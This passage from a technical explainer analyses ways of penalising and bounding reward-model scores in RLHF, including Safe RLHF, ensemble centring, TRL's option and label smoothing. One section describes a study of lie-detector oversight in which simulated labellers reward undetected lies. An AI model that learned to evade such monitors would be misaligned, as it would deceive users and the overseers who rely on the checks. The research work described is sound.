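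That paper uses a logistic prior instead of a Gaussian one. This prior has the same effect as adding two fictitious games for each item, one won and one lost. Every item then has an arrow to the fictitious opponent and an arrow back, so Zermelo's condition always holds. For one pair with one label, and an opponent whose score is 0, the best margin is 1.06, which corresponds to a fitted probability of 74%. This is much more cautious than the 98% that μ = 0.01 gives for a single label.

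*Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses the same prior and notes that it also removes the free offset, so the scores don't need to be normalised separately. For the Gaussian version, *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that the estimate is always well defined and that standard optimisers find it quickly. Tournesol, a platform where people compare online videos, uses this estimate to turn each user's comparisons into scores. The proof relies on every item having its own adjustable score, but a reward model computes its scores from shared weights, so the penalised loss can have many local minima and two training runs can end with different scores.

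μ = 0.01 is hard to defend as a belief about how widely scores vary. If scores had a standard deviation of 10, the difference between two random scores would have a standard deviation of 14, and half of all pairs would differ by more than 9.5. In those pairs, fewer than one person in 10,000 would choose the less popular response. In Stiennon et al., however, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of summary comparisons. With μ = 1, about 72% of people would choose the more popular response in a typical pair, which is much closer to how human judges behave. Published recipes use coefficients around a hundred times smaller than that. These seem better understood as a way to keep scores from growing too large than as an estimate of how widely scores vary.

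One could also estimate the coefficient from the data. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) does this for Thurstone's model, using pairwise empirical Bayes. The reward-model recipes described below that state a coefficient use a fixed, round number.

The analogy with a prior also fails when the same response appears in many pairs. A prior counts once per response, however many comparisons include it, so enough evidence can outweigh it. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 10 on each score, the best margin between A and B is 3.91 if one judge prefers A and 7.84 if a hundred judges all do. But code that adds the penalty to every pair counts it a hundred times too, so the best margin stays at 3.91.

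#### Prompts with different spreads

The prior's most doubtful assumption is that scores vary by the same amount for every prompt. Responses to an arithmetic question may be right or wrong, and nearly everyone will prefer a right one. Responses to a request for a short poem may all be about equally good, so that people choose largely by taste.

Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 4 for the arithmetic question and 0.5 for the poem. The matching coefficients are 1/4² = 0.0625 and 1/0.5² = 4. With one recorded vote on each prompt, the best margin would be 2.48 for the arithmetic pair and 0.22 for the poems, or fitted probabilities of 92% and 56%. One vote is good evidence of what people in general prefer for the arithmetic question but weak evidence for the poems. A shared coefficient would give both pairs the same margin, at least if their scores could move freely. With a coefficient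 of 0.01, that margin is 3.91 and the probability is 98%. Any difference a real reward model learns between the two kinds of prompt has to come from patterns across many pairs, not from the penalty.

Hou and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption fails in practice. They plotted their reward model's scores for different kinds of task and found large disparities within and between tasks. They attribute these to factors such as differences in style and length, and to how well the reward model can tell responses apart on each task. They conclude that a high score isn't a reliable sign of a good response unless one takes the prompt into account, so in reinforcement learning they subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt. If the plotted scores come from the penalised model, as seems likely, the penalty did not make scores comparable across tasks.

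### From a code file to Safe RLHF

The squared-score penalty was circulating among open-source developers by the spring of 2023, when OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, was training open reward models for its chat assistant. A developer called shahules786 posted a loss function on GitHub, last changed in May of that year, that forms every possible pair from a ranking of responses. For each pair, it computes the pairwise logistic loss and adds a coefficient, β, times the mean of the two squared scores. This β is the same quantity as μ here and is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

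Later that year the penalty appeared in a widely used research recipe, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). To train a chat assistant to be both helpful and harmless, they asked annotators to judge the two qualities separately. They then trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm, with higher scores for more harmful responses. Each model started from a language model with seven billion parameters. Both loss functions include the mean squared score multiplied by a constant. Dai and colleagues say they added this term to improve generalisation and stabilise training.

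They ran the whole process three times, collecting new responses and labels in each round. For both networks, the coefficient was 0 in the first round and 0.01 in the other two. The accuracies below are the share of test pairs that each network ranked correctly.

| Round | μ | Reward model accuracy | Cost model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.1% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 77.3% | 74.2% |

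This table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the data also changed between rounds. The responses in each round came from the newest version of the assistant, and from the second round on, the researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The test pairs changed too, so a difference of two or three points could easily come from the data. Dai and colleagues didn't run an ablation, which would have meant training twice on the same data, with and without the term. Their stated reasons for adding it may well be right, but the experiments don't test them. The other training settings in their tables for the two networks, including two passes through the data and a weight decay of 0.1, stayed the same in all three rounds.

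#### The penalty in a cost model

The same term has a different effect in the cost model, because a cost of zero has a meaning there. Annotators also labelled each response as harmful or harmless. The loss adds −log σ(C) for a harmful response, where C is its cost score, and −log σ(−C) for a harmless one. Dai and colleagues interpret these additions as comparisons with an imaginary response on the border between harmful and harmless, which has a cost of zero. Adding 100 to every cost would therefore change the loss.

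The labels also push the scores further from zero. For a pair with one harmful and one harmless response, the costs that minimise the loss at μ = 0.01 are about 3.4 and −3.4, compared with ±1.96 in the reward model. If both responses are harmful, they are about 5.4 for the worse one and 2.5 for the other. These don't sum to zero because both labels push the costs up. In the cost model, the penalty mainly shrinks scores towards the border and no longer guarantees that each pair is centred.

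The squared penalty is also too weak to correct a cost with the wrong sign. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives an example in which annotators repeatedly judge a harmless response more harmful than an even safer one, whose cost is −0.9. Each comparison pushes the harmless response's cost up, and its harmless label pushes the cost down. The paper calculates that about two comparisons per label are enough to bring the cost to 0.1, just inside the harmful range. The calculation leaves out the squared-score term, but including it would barely change the result. At a cost of 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the derivative of μC²/2 is 0.001, while the derivative of each comparison's loss has a magnitude of 0.27. Even a much stronger penalty could only bring the cost closer to zero, not below it.

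#### ChatGLM and the later recipes

Hou and colleagues added the term because the distribution of scores swung widely while their reward model was training, which they took as a sign of instability. Their penalty is the sum of the two squared scores in a pair rather than the mean, so a given coefficient is twice as strong as in Safe RLHF. They don't report their coefficient, but it was presumably well below 1. A coefficient of 1 on the sum would be equivalent to μ = 2, and the best margin for a one-sided label would then be only 0.40, a fitted probability of 60%.

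Before training, they removed contradictory annotations, including loops of wins such as A over B, B over C and C over A. This took away one of the natural limits on the size of the scores, which helps to explain what the penalty was doing.

However, their 32-billion-parameter reward model ordered only 68% of its training pairs correctly, and the six-billion-parameter one only 64%. When about a third of the training pairs have negative margins, scaling up all the scores soon raises the loss. If every margin had the same size and 68% had the right sign, the loss would be lowest at a size of log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75, even without a penalty. Runaway growth in scale is therefore an unlikely cause of the swings. A drifting offset is more plausible, since the pairwise loss does not constrain it. If that is right, the penalty helped ChatGLM by centring the scores, and the shrinking was a side effect.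 Hou and colleagues did not report a run without the term, so this remains a guess.

Several later projects that build on Safe RLHF have kept its approach to regularisation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the cost model but keeps the original reward loss, including the squared-score term. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to prompts with images, adds "an extra regularization term" to the losses of both its reward model and its cost model. It cites generalisation and stability, almost the same reasons that Dai and colleagues give. It doesn't give the formula, but the term is most likely the squared-score penalty.

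*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) lists a "regularization" setting of 0.001 for its reward models, in a table that resembles the one in *Safe RLHF*. If the setting refers to the same penalty as in *Safe RLHF*, the best margin for a one-sided label rises from 3.91 to 5.83, so the penalty would allow scores about 50% larger.

The name "L2 regularization" can mislead anyone comparing these recipes. It usually means a penalty on a network's squared weights, which Hou and colleagues say their penalty on squared scores resembles. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), which trains a reward model to grade mathematical reasoning, uses the name for a third formula, the pair-sum penalty λ(r⁺ + r⁻)². This penalty contains only the first of the two terms in the identity above, so it centres the two scores but does not limit the margin between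 them.

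## Penalising the sum of a pair or a batch

The squared-score penalty centres a pair and shrinks its margin at the same time. Developers who want only the centring can keep the part that depends on the sum of the two scores and drop the rest. This gives the pair-sum penalty, and the loss on one pair becomes

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) + λ (r⁺ + r⁻)²

If s is the sum of the scores and m is the margin, the derivative of this loss is −σ(−m) + 2λs with respect to the preferred score and σ(−m) + 2λs with respect to the rejected one. The penalty adds the same term, 2λs, to both derivatives, so it moves the two scores up or down together and does not directly change the margin.

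| Scores | Margin | Pairwise loss | Pair-sum penalty, λ = 0.01 | Squared-score penalty, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 and 8 | 2 | 0.13 | 3.24 | 0.82 |
| 5 and −5 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 50 and −50 | 100 | almost 0 | 0 | 25 |

If the penalty is λ times the squared sum of a pair's scores, it is 324λ for scores of 10 and 8 but zero for scores of 5 and −5, even though their margin is five times as large. When the data contain only one pair and the label always favours the same response, the best sum is zero, but the best margin is still infinite, as it is without the penalty.

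Penalising the squared sum of a pair's scores stops both from drifting far in the same direction, but it lets them move apart as far as the pairwise loss pushes them. Descriptions of the penalty often omit this limitation. For example, 1Cademy's *Regularized Pairwise Loss Function for Reward Model Training*, a page of course notes on language models, presents the penalty as a way to keep scores from becoming excessively large.

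### Lining up an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues introduced the term so that they could combine reward models by the median or the minimum despite their different offsets. In the earlier example, two models scored response A higher and a third scored response B higher. After centring each model's pair of scores, A gets 0.5 and B gets −0.5 in each of the first two models, while A gets −1 and B gets 1 in the third. The lowest score is −1 for A and −0.5 for B, so the lowest-score rule picks B, regardless of any offsets in the original models.

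The same problem affects another rule they tried, the mean across models minus the standard deviation, which lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. If the models have different offsets, most of that standard deviation may reflect the offsets rather than disagreement about the response.

They used a coefficient of 0.01 on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant. A third task didn't need the term because its reward models learned from examples labelled individually for whether one text follows from another, and such labels already fix the zero point.

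The formula in the paper has a sign error. Eisenstein and colleagues define the objective, which training should maximise, as the average of log σ(m) plus the coefficient times the average squared sum. As printed, this rewards large sums. With a coefficient of 0.01, the objective would be 412 higher for scores of 102 and 101 than for scores of 2 and 1, and it would have no maximum. They write that the term pulls the sums towards zero, so they presumably meant to subtract it. Their results are consistent with subtraction. A single response from the starting policy scored between about 0.6 and 0.8 on average, for both tasks and for three sizes of reward model, whereas the printed sign would have driven scores away from zero. An average slightly above zero is expected, because they had fine-tuned the policy on good responses while the centred pairs include rejected ones.

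The paper has no ablation of the term, so it doesn't tell us how badly the median or the minimum would have done without it. It does compare the rules with one another. With ensembles of five three-billion-parameter models that differed from pretraining onwards, they picked the best of 64 summaries and asked a larger reward model how often the result beat a summary from the starting policy:

| Rule | Win rate | Needs aligned offsets? |
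|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.0% | No |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | Yes |
| Median | 88.9% | Yes |
| Minimum | 88.3% | Yes |
| Average single model | 85.3% | No |

The mean performed best, and it would have worked without centring. But on the same task with the smallest reward models, the two most cautious rules beat the mean by at most about one percentage point. So the pair-sum penalty made a fair comparison possible, but the rules that depend on it were not very valuable.

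In best-of-n selection, offsets can also be removed without changing the training. All n candidates answer the same prompt, so one can subtract each model's average score over the candidates from its individual scores before combining the models. This removes C(x) exactly, even for prompts unlike any in the training data. A penalty only teaches the network to centre its training pairs, and the centring may not carry over to other prompts. A penalty has a clearer advantage in reinforcement learning when the policy writes only one response per prompt, because there are no other responses to average over.

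### Three ranked responses

The penalty doesn't restrict the margin in a single pair, but it does in a ranking. Suppose people rank three responses, A above B above C, with scores a, b and c, and the training code compares all three pairs. If a + b and a + c are both zero, then b equals c, so b + c can be zero only if all three scores are zero. Any difference between the scores therefore incurs a penalty.

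The best scores are symmetric, with B at 0 and C at −a. The three sums are then a, 0 and −a, and the total loss is

2 log(1 + e^−a) + log(1 + e^−2a) + 2λa²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

σ(−a) + σ(−2a) = 2λa

The value of a settles at 4.67 for λ = 0.001, 2.86 for λ = 0.01 and 1.35 for λ = 0.1. The penalty gives finite scores here even though it puts no limit on the margin of a lone pair.

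The squared-score penalty with μ = 0.01 also gave 2.86, 0 and −2.86 for this ranking, and the match is exact. For n responses compared in all pairs, the squared pair sums add up to

(n − 2) × (sum of the squared scores) + (sum of the scores)²

The second term vanishes once the scores are centred. The squared-score penalty, charged on every pair, comes to (n − 1)/2 times the sum of the squared scores. So for centred scores and equal coefficients:

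| Responses ranked | Pair-sum penalty, as a multiple of the summed squares | Squared-score penalty, as a multiple of the summed squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

With four or more ranked responses, the penalty that is supposed only to centre the scores shrinks them more than the penalty designed to shrink them. For four responses and λ = 0.01, the optimal scores are about 3.10, 0.96, −0.96 and −3.10.

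The problem can occur even without a full set of pairs. Suppose the data compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, and B loses to A but beats C. To make both sums zero, the scores would have to be a, −a and a, which puts C above B whenever A is above B. In a pair whose sum is zero, the winner has a positive score and the loser a negative one, so B would need a negative score to lose to A and a positive score to beat C.

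At least if every response has its own freely adjustable score, one response that both wins and loses is enough to keep its own score finite, along with every score linked to it by a chain of comparisons. Without such a response, the winners' scores can all rise and the losers' scores all fall by the same amount, without limit and without increasing the penalty. A response that both wins and loses can't take part in this growth. Its opponents can't either, because their sums with it would move away from zero, and the same applies to their opponents. Zermelo's condition for finite scores without a penalty is much harder to meet, since it requires a path of wins from every item to every other.

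Most preference data sets compare each response once, so they don't meet even this weaker condition. Data sets made by splitting rankings into pairs do meet it, and for these the choice of λ also sets the scale of the scores.

#### When the network can't centre every pair

Shared weights can produce a similar limit on ordinary pairs. A reward model that has learned features of good writing will tend to score two good answers to one prompt above zero and two bad answers to another prompt below zero, so neither pair sums to zero. Doubling all the scores during training then doubles these sums and quadruples the penalty on them.

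For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose that every pair has margin m and that the pair sums have a root-mean-square size of m/2. The average penalty is then λm²/4, which equals the margin's contribution to a squared-score penalty with μ = λ. At λ = 0.01 the best margin would be 3.91 instead of infinity. The network can avoid this effect without raising the pairwise loss by learning to centre its pairs better, and a large network probably will on its training data. Until it does, the pair-sum penalty also limits the scale of the scores.

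### The batch-mean penalty

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed to centre a whole training batch instead of each pair. They call the method batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. For a batch of |B| pairs, and so 2|B| scores, they add λ times the square of the average score:

λ × [ (sum of all scores in the batch) / 2|B| ]²

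With a batch of one pair, this penalty is the pair-sum penalty with a quarter of the coefficient. With larger batches it is much less restrictive. A pair with scores of 10 and 8 incurs no penalty if another pair in the batch has scores of −8 and −10. The ranking with scores a, 0 and −a is also unpenalised for any a, so the pair-sum penalty's limit on rankings no longer applies.

Batches are random, though, so pairs with opposite offsets don't always meet. If the pairs are independent draws from the data, the expected penalty is

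λ × [ (overall average score)² + (variance of the pair sums) / 4|B| ]

The first term fixes the offset that all prompts share. The second resembles a very weak pair-sum penalty. Hong and colleagues used batches of 128 pairs and, in most experiments, λ = 0.001, so the coefficient on the variance of the sums is 0.001/512, or about two millionths. If half of the pairs have a mean score of 5 and the other half −5, the batch-mean penalty averages 0.0002 per batch, whereas a pair-sum penalty with λ = 0.01 is 1 for every pair. The second term is stronger if the code computes the average separately on each processor, over a handful of pairs at a time, but it is still far weaker than the pair-sum penalty.

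The batch-mean penalty would therefore do little for an ensemble whose offsets vary from prompt to prompt. Hong and colleagues wanted instead to stop hidden states from spreading out.

Hong and colleagues found that the length of the head's weight vector stayed close to its starting value of 1 during training, while the distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses kept growing, so scores grew mainly through the layers below the head. They attribute the head's stability to the size of its gradient, but their training schedule would produce much the same result. A pass through 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 steps. At their learning rate of 0.000003 for three-billion-parameter models, an optimiser such as Adam would move each weight by roughly 0.001 at most, and the head's weights typically start at around 0.02. The head might well grow too in a longer run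 with a higher learning rate.

### A loss and a gradient that don't match

To limit the spread of hidden states, a penalty has to pull large positive scores down and large negative scores up. The printed batch-mean penalty can't do this. Write r̄ for the average score in the batch. Each score enters r̄ with weight 1/2|B|, so the derivative of r̄² with respect to any score is

2 r̄ × 1/2|B| = r̄/|B|

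This is the same number for every score in the batch. When the average is positive, the penalty pushes every score down equally, including those already far below zero. When the average is zero, it does nothing.

Hong and colleagues print a different gradient, r/|B|, where r is the response's own score. They multiply it by the head's weights to get the gradient for the hidden state. r/|B| is the derivative of the mean of r² over the batch, which is the squared-score penalty. The table compares the derivatives of the penalties for a batch of two pairs. The first pair has scores of 6 and 2 and the second has scores of 1 and −1, so the average is 2. The coefficients are 1 for the batch-mean and squared-score penalties and ¼ for the pair-sum penalty. A positive number means that training lowers the score.

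| Score | Batch-mean penalty | Pair-sum penalty | Squared-score penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Each column averages 1, so all three penalties push the overall offset down equally hard. The pair-sum penalty applies its push to the pair that is off centre. Only the squared-score penalty treats the two scores within a pair differently, so only it narrows the margins.

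The mismatch matters most for outliers. If one score in a batch of 256 is 100 and the others average zero, the batch average is 0.39. The batch-mean penalty then pushes all 256 scores down equally, each with a gradient of 0.003λ, whereas the printed gradient for the outlier is 0.78λ. Hong and colleagues say that the penalty prevents excessive growth because the gradient "is proportional to r(x, y)", but this describes the gradient they print, not the actual gradient of their loss.

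Only their released code can settle which version they ran, because the plots in the paper are consistent with both. When they trained a policy against three-billion-parameter reward models, the average score rose from roughly 1 to 3 under the plain reward model and from roughly −0.75 to 1 under the penalised one. The penalty moved the scores towards zero but hardly changed the size of the rise, as one would expect from a batch-mean penalty. A squared-score penalty could have produced the same result, however, because a coefficient of 0.001 is too small to shrink scores much in 400 steps. With scores of 1 and −1, the pairwise loss pushes the margin up with a gradient of 0.12, while the penalty pulls it down with a gradient of 0.001.

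With eight-billion-parameter models, the scores rose from about −11 to −5 under the plain model and only from −1 to 1 under the penalised one. The penalty may have shrunk the scores, but the plain model was Skywork-Reward, a public model that another team had trained, so a difference in training settings could also explain the gap.

If Hong and colleagues ran the loss as printed, their explanation for its benefits can't be right, because pushing all hidden states equally doesn't directly bring them closer together. If they ran the squared-score version, the explanation is possible, although the push is weak. This doubt doesn't affect their accuracy results, which favour the penalty in most comparisons. Developers who want to reproduce those results should check the code before copying the formula.

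### The option in TRL

Most developers who come across the pair-sum penalty probably do so in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models on preferences and rewards. Rylan Schaeffer added it in 2024, in pull request 1932, as an option that is off by default. Setting the parameter `center_rewards_coefficient` adds that coefficient times the squared sum of the two scores to the pairwise loss. TRL minimises the loss, so adding the term is correct, and the sign error in the original paper does not affect it. The suggested value is 0.01, which Eisenstein and colleagues used in their experiments.

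Hugging Face's case for using this penalty has changed. Early versions of its documentation page *Reward Modeling* said that a mean of zero is preferable "in many scenarios", without naming any, and that people often get one by computing the average score and subtracting it. By August 2026, Hugging Face had replaced this with the argument from the free offset. The newer argument is better because the pairwise loss does leave the offset undetermined, but it doesn't explain why a developer with only one reward model should care.

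Hugging Face does not claim in either version of the page that the option makes a reward model more accurate or keeps its scores small, and the page contains no results. Hugging Face still referred readers to the pull request for "reference results" in April 2025, but that reference is gone from the August 2026 version. The only support the documentation gives for recommending 0.01 is a paper that used that value without testing alternatives.

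Subtracting the average score after training is a reasonable substitute in some cases. It removes an offset common to all prompts, takes one line of code, and can't interfere with learning. But it leaves prompt-specific offsets in place, which the pair-sum penalty reduces.

TRL's centring option does little to limit the scale of the scores. By default, the August 2026 version makes three passes through the data with no weight decay, so the scores have ample time to grow on pairs that the network can fit. Turning on the centring term does not change the gradient on each margin. The library expects each training example to contain one preferred and one rejected response, but a developer can turn a ranking into several such examples. The same response then appears in more than one example, and the term begins to limit the spread of the scores, as in the three-response case.

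EasyDeL, another training library, has an option with the same name that is on by default, with a coefficient of 0.1. Its guide, *Reward Model Training*, describes the option as helping to prevent "overly positive or negative rewards to all inputs", which describes an offset well. If the formula is the same as in TRL, the tenfold larger coefficient does not change the best margin of a lone pair, but it lowers the top score in a ranking of three from 2.86 to 1.35.

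TRL logs the average score and the average margin separately, so developers can watch both effects during training. If the option is on and each response appears in only one comparison, the average score should approach zero while the margin keeps rising. But an average near zero is only weak evidence that individual pairs are centred, because large positive offsets on some prompts can cancel large negative offsets on others.

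## Other ways to limit or enlarge scores

Developers can change the size of a reward model's scores in many other ways, which people often confuse with the penalties above. Most of these methods can be sorted by whether they act on the individual scores, which is necessary to fix the offset. A loss that depends only on the margin may limit the scale but can't fix the offset.

### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks a network's parameters rather than its outputs. It usually adds (δ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, where θ is the list of all parameters and δ is a small coefficient. On separable data, enlarging the head's weights is enough to bring the loss close to zero, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also proves. Weight decay penalizes larger weights, so it opposes this growth in scores.

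The penalty on the head's weights for a given margin depends on how far apart the hidden states are. To give a pair a margin of m, the head needs a weight vector of length at least m/‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, which makes the penalty at least δm²/(2‖h⁺ − h⁻‖²). If the two hidden states move twice as far apart, this minimum falls to a quarter of its value. The squared-score penalty stays at μm²/4 regardless of the distance. This difference matters because Hong and colleagues found that scores grew mainly through the hidden states while the head's length barely changed.

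Weight decay also affects the offset, since it shrinks the weights on prompt-only features, which get no gradient from the pairwise loss. But it works very slowly in fine-tuning. AdamW, the version of Adam that applies decay as a separate step, multiplies each weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, a thousand steps remove 0.1% of a weight. That may be why Afsharrad and colleagues saw no improvement from it.

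Much stronger weight decay can make a pretrained model forget what it had learned, because decay pulls every parameter towards zero and the model's useful weights aren't near zero. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) warns of this forgetting, treating weight decay as a normal prior centred on zero for every parameter. Developers could avoid the problem by decaying only the new head.

### Methods that act on the hidden states

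Training a randomly initialised reward head can distort the features that the language model learned earlier. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original text-generating layer next to the reward head and train both on the same hidden states. Their method, GRM, minimises

(1 − α) × pairwise loss + α × text-generation loss

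In the simplest of the three versions, the second term is −log σ(β log π(y⁺|x)), where π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the text-generating layer gives to the preferred response and β is a constant. The term falls as that probability rises. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) had already added an ordinary language-modelling loss on preferred responses.

Neither method limits the scores. Multiplying the reward head's weights by ten makes every score ten times larger but leaves the text-generation loss unchanged, because the hidden states stay the same. Changing the head's constant b doesn't affect that loss either. GRM may well help a reward model on unfamiliar data, but if it does, it is because it preserves useful features.

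*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) changes how much each pair counts. The gradient for the head has length σ(−m)‖h⁺ − h⁻‖, so a pair with distant hidden states moves the head more than an equally misjudged pair with similar ones. Two solutions to a coding problem that differ by one bug typically have similar hidden states. The paper's method, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance divided by the pair's own distance. If the average is 10, a pair 2 apart gets a weight of 5 and a pair 20 apart gets 0.5.

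Multiplying a loss by a positive number doesn't move its minimum, so the best margin for a one-sided label is still infinite and the loss still doesn't determine the offset. Xie and colleagues also tried layer normalisation before the head, which rescales all hidden states to a similar length. For a hidden state with 2,048 entries, that length is about 45 before any learned rescaling, so a head of length 1 can't produce scores beyond about ±45, but scores can still exceed that range if the head grows during training.

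### Label smoothing

Label smoothing treats every recorded choice as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing rate of α, the loss on a pair is

−(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log σ(−m)

Label smoothing at rate α gives each pair the loss it would have if a fraction α of judges had disagreed with the recorded choice. For a pair with a one-sided label, this loss is lowest when the chosen response scores log((1 − α)/α) higher than the rejected one. At α = 0.05, that margin is log 19 ≈ 2.94.

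Label smoothing with α = 0.05 changes the push on the margin m from σ(−m) to σ(−m) − α. The push drops from 0.50 to 0.45 at a margin of 0 and from 0.12 to 0.07 at a margin of 2. Beyond 2.94 it becomes a pull that lowers the margin, but this pull never exceeds 0.05. The pull from the squared-score penalty keeps growing with the margin, and at μ = 0.01 it passes 0.05 once the margin passes 10. On a pair with a recorded 75–25 split, smoothing lowers the margin that minimizes the loss from 1.10 to 0.97.

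Christiano and colleagues made a similar allowance for people who answer at random, but they changed the predicted probability instead of the label. The loss becomes −log(0.9σ(m) + 0.05), which keeps falling as the margin m grows, so the best margin is infinite again.

#### A recipe that combines smoothing and centring

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, use smoothing and the pair-sum penalty together. They study whether a lie detector can make a chat assistant more honest. The detector reads a language model's internal activations and flags responses that look deceptive. A careful labeller judges the flagged responses, and a cheap labeller, who falls for plausible lies, judges the rest. They then train reward models on the resulting choices, starting from language models with up to 405 billion parameters.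 Training maximises the average of

0.95 log σ(m) + 0.05 log σ(−m) − 0.001 (r⁺ + r⁻)²

The smoothed terms depend only on the margin and the penalty only on the sum, so for a lone pair with a one-sided label each can be solved without the other:

| Smoothing rate | Pair-sum coefficient λ | Best sum | Best margin | The two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | any | infinite | – |
| 0.05 | 0 | any | 2.94 | 101.47 and 98.53, for example |
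| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | infinite | – |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0 | 2.94 | ±1.47 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.94 | ±1.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 | 4.60 | ±2.30 |

Smoothing sets the scale of the scores, while their offset depends on the centring penalty. Raising the penalty's coefficient λ tenfold centres the pair of scores faster but doesn't change their final values. With the squared-score penalty, a single coefficient controls both scale and offset.

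The labellers are simulated, so the true preferences are known. They assign a value of 2 to an undetected lie, 1 to a true response and −1 to a flagged lie, then choose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. They therefore choose an undetected lie over a true response 73% of the time, and a flagged lie over a true response 12% of the time. A reward model that learned these probabilities exactly would give margins of 1 and 2. Smoothing shrinks them to 0.89 and 1.68. The figure of 2.94 applies only to pairs whose individual labels the network has memorised.

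A known scale is useful in their next stage, reinforcement learning, where a response that reaches the length limit without ending loses 10 points. That is more than three times the 2.94, so a good score is unlikely to make up for it. If the reward model had margins of 50, the same deduction might hardly matter.

### Target margins and weighted pairs

A hinge loss stops pushing once the margin reaches a target k:

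loss = max(0, k − m)

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) tests a hinge loss among other alternatives. With a target margin of k = 1, the gradient with respect to the margin has size 1 below the target and 0 above it. The loss therefore stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1, but does not reduce margins that overshoot. Changing k only changes the scale of the scores, so doubling it doubles the margin needed for zero loss.

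"Margin loss" can also mean something close to the opposite. *UltraFeedback* (2023) trains its reward model with

−log σ(m − a)

where a is the difference between the ratings that the two responses received. The push becomes σ(a − m). For a pair rated 3 points apart, the push at a margin of 3 is 0.50, where the plain loss gives 0.05. The best margin for a one-sided label is still infinite, and the scores get there sooner. Under a squared-score penalty with μ = 0.01, an annotated difference of 3 raises the best margin from 3.91 to 6.41.

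In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) multiply each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, a, which gives −a log σ(m). They cite earlier tests in which this beat both the plain loss and the version with the margin inside the logarithm. It enlarges the scores less than the inside margin does; with a = 3 and μ = 0.01, the best margin is 4.82.

Wang and colleagues' labeling method removes disagreement between annotators before training. Three to five annotators grade how much better one response in each pair is, from "slightly better" to "much better". The method keeps the three grades that agree most, averages them and rounds the result. If two annotators slightly prefer response A and one slightly prefers B, the average rounds to zero and the pair is dropped. Every remaining pair has a label that favors one response, even though several people judged it.

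Two more variants in *Skywork-Reward* leave the offset free as well. One divides the margin by a temperature T, giving −log σ(m/T). This is a change of units: with T = 2, the best margin on a 75–25 pair is 2.20 rather than 1.10. The other is focal loss, which shrinks the loss on pairs that the reward model already orders well. One form of it, which comes from the developers of the language model InternLM2, multiplies the pairwise loss by

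(1 − 2 max(σ(m) − 0.5, 0))^γ

With γ = 2, the gradient's magnitude at a margin of 3 falls from 0.047 under the plain loss to 0.0013. Late in training, the margin on a single pair trained alone keeps growing, but roughly as (1/3) log t instead of log t, where t is training time.

### Limits on individual scores

The bluntest way to bound scores is to build the bound into the network. A bounded head passes its raw output z through a function that levels off, such as

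r = 5 tanh(z/5)

Every score then lies between −5 and 5, even for new responses, which no penalty can guarantee. When a label is one-sided, the loss is lowest with the two scores at opposite ends of the range, so the raw outputs still grow without limit. Responses keep their order in principle, but the differences between scores near the top become very small. Raw outputs of 10 and 20 become 4.82 and 4.997, and in the low-precision arithmetic common in language models, raw outputs of 20 and 50 both become 5.

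A bounded head only loosely fixes the offset. Scores of 4 and 2.9 fit a 75–25 pair as well as 0.55 and −0.55 do.

The InternLM2 developers keep an ordinary head and put the limit in the loss. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), they wanted scores to be stable and consistent from one training run to another, so they added a logarithmic barrier that confines scores to the range from −5 to 5:

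−λ [log(r + 5) + log(5 − r)]

The barrier's slope is λ × 2r/(25 − r²). Without the factor λ, the slope is 0.08 at a score of 1, 0.89 at 4 and 9.9 at 4.9, and it rises without limit as the score approaches 5. Near zero, the barrier is roughly λr²/25 plus a constant, so it acts as a squared-score penalty there. If the barrier applies to both responses in a single pair with λ = 0.01, the scores that minimize the loss for a one-sided label are ±2.85.

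The formula is undefined outside the range, because a score of 6 would require the logarithm of −1. Code that uses it has to start with scores inside the range or clip them. The barrier applies only during training, so a new response can still score outside the range, at 7 for example.

Peng, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal*, use a softer bound. Their model subtracts an estimate of the expected score for the prompt, which leaves an advantage, a. The loss on a pair is

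−log σ(a⁺ − a⁻) − log σ(2.5 − a⁺) − log σ(2.5 + a⁻)

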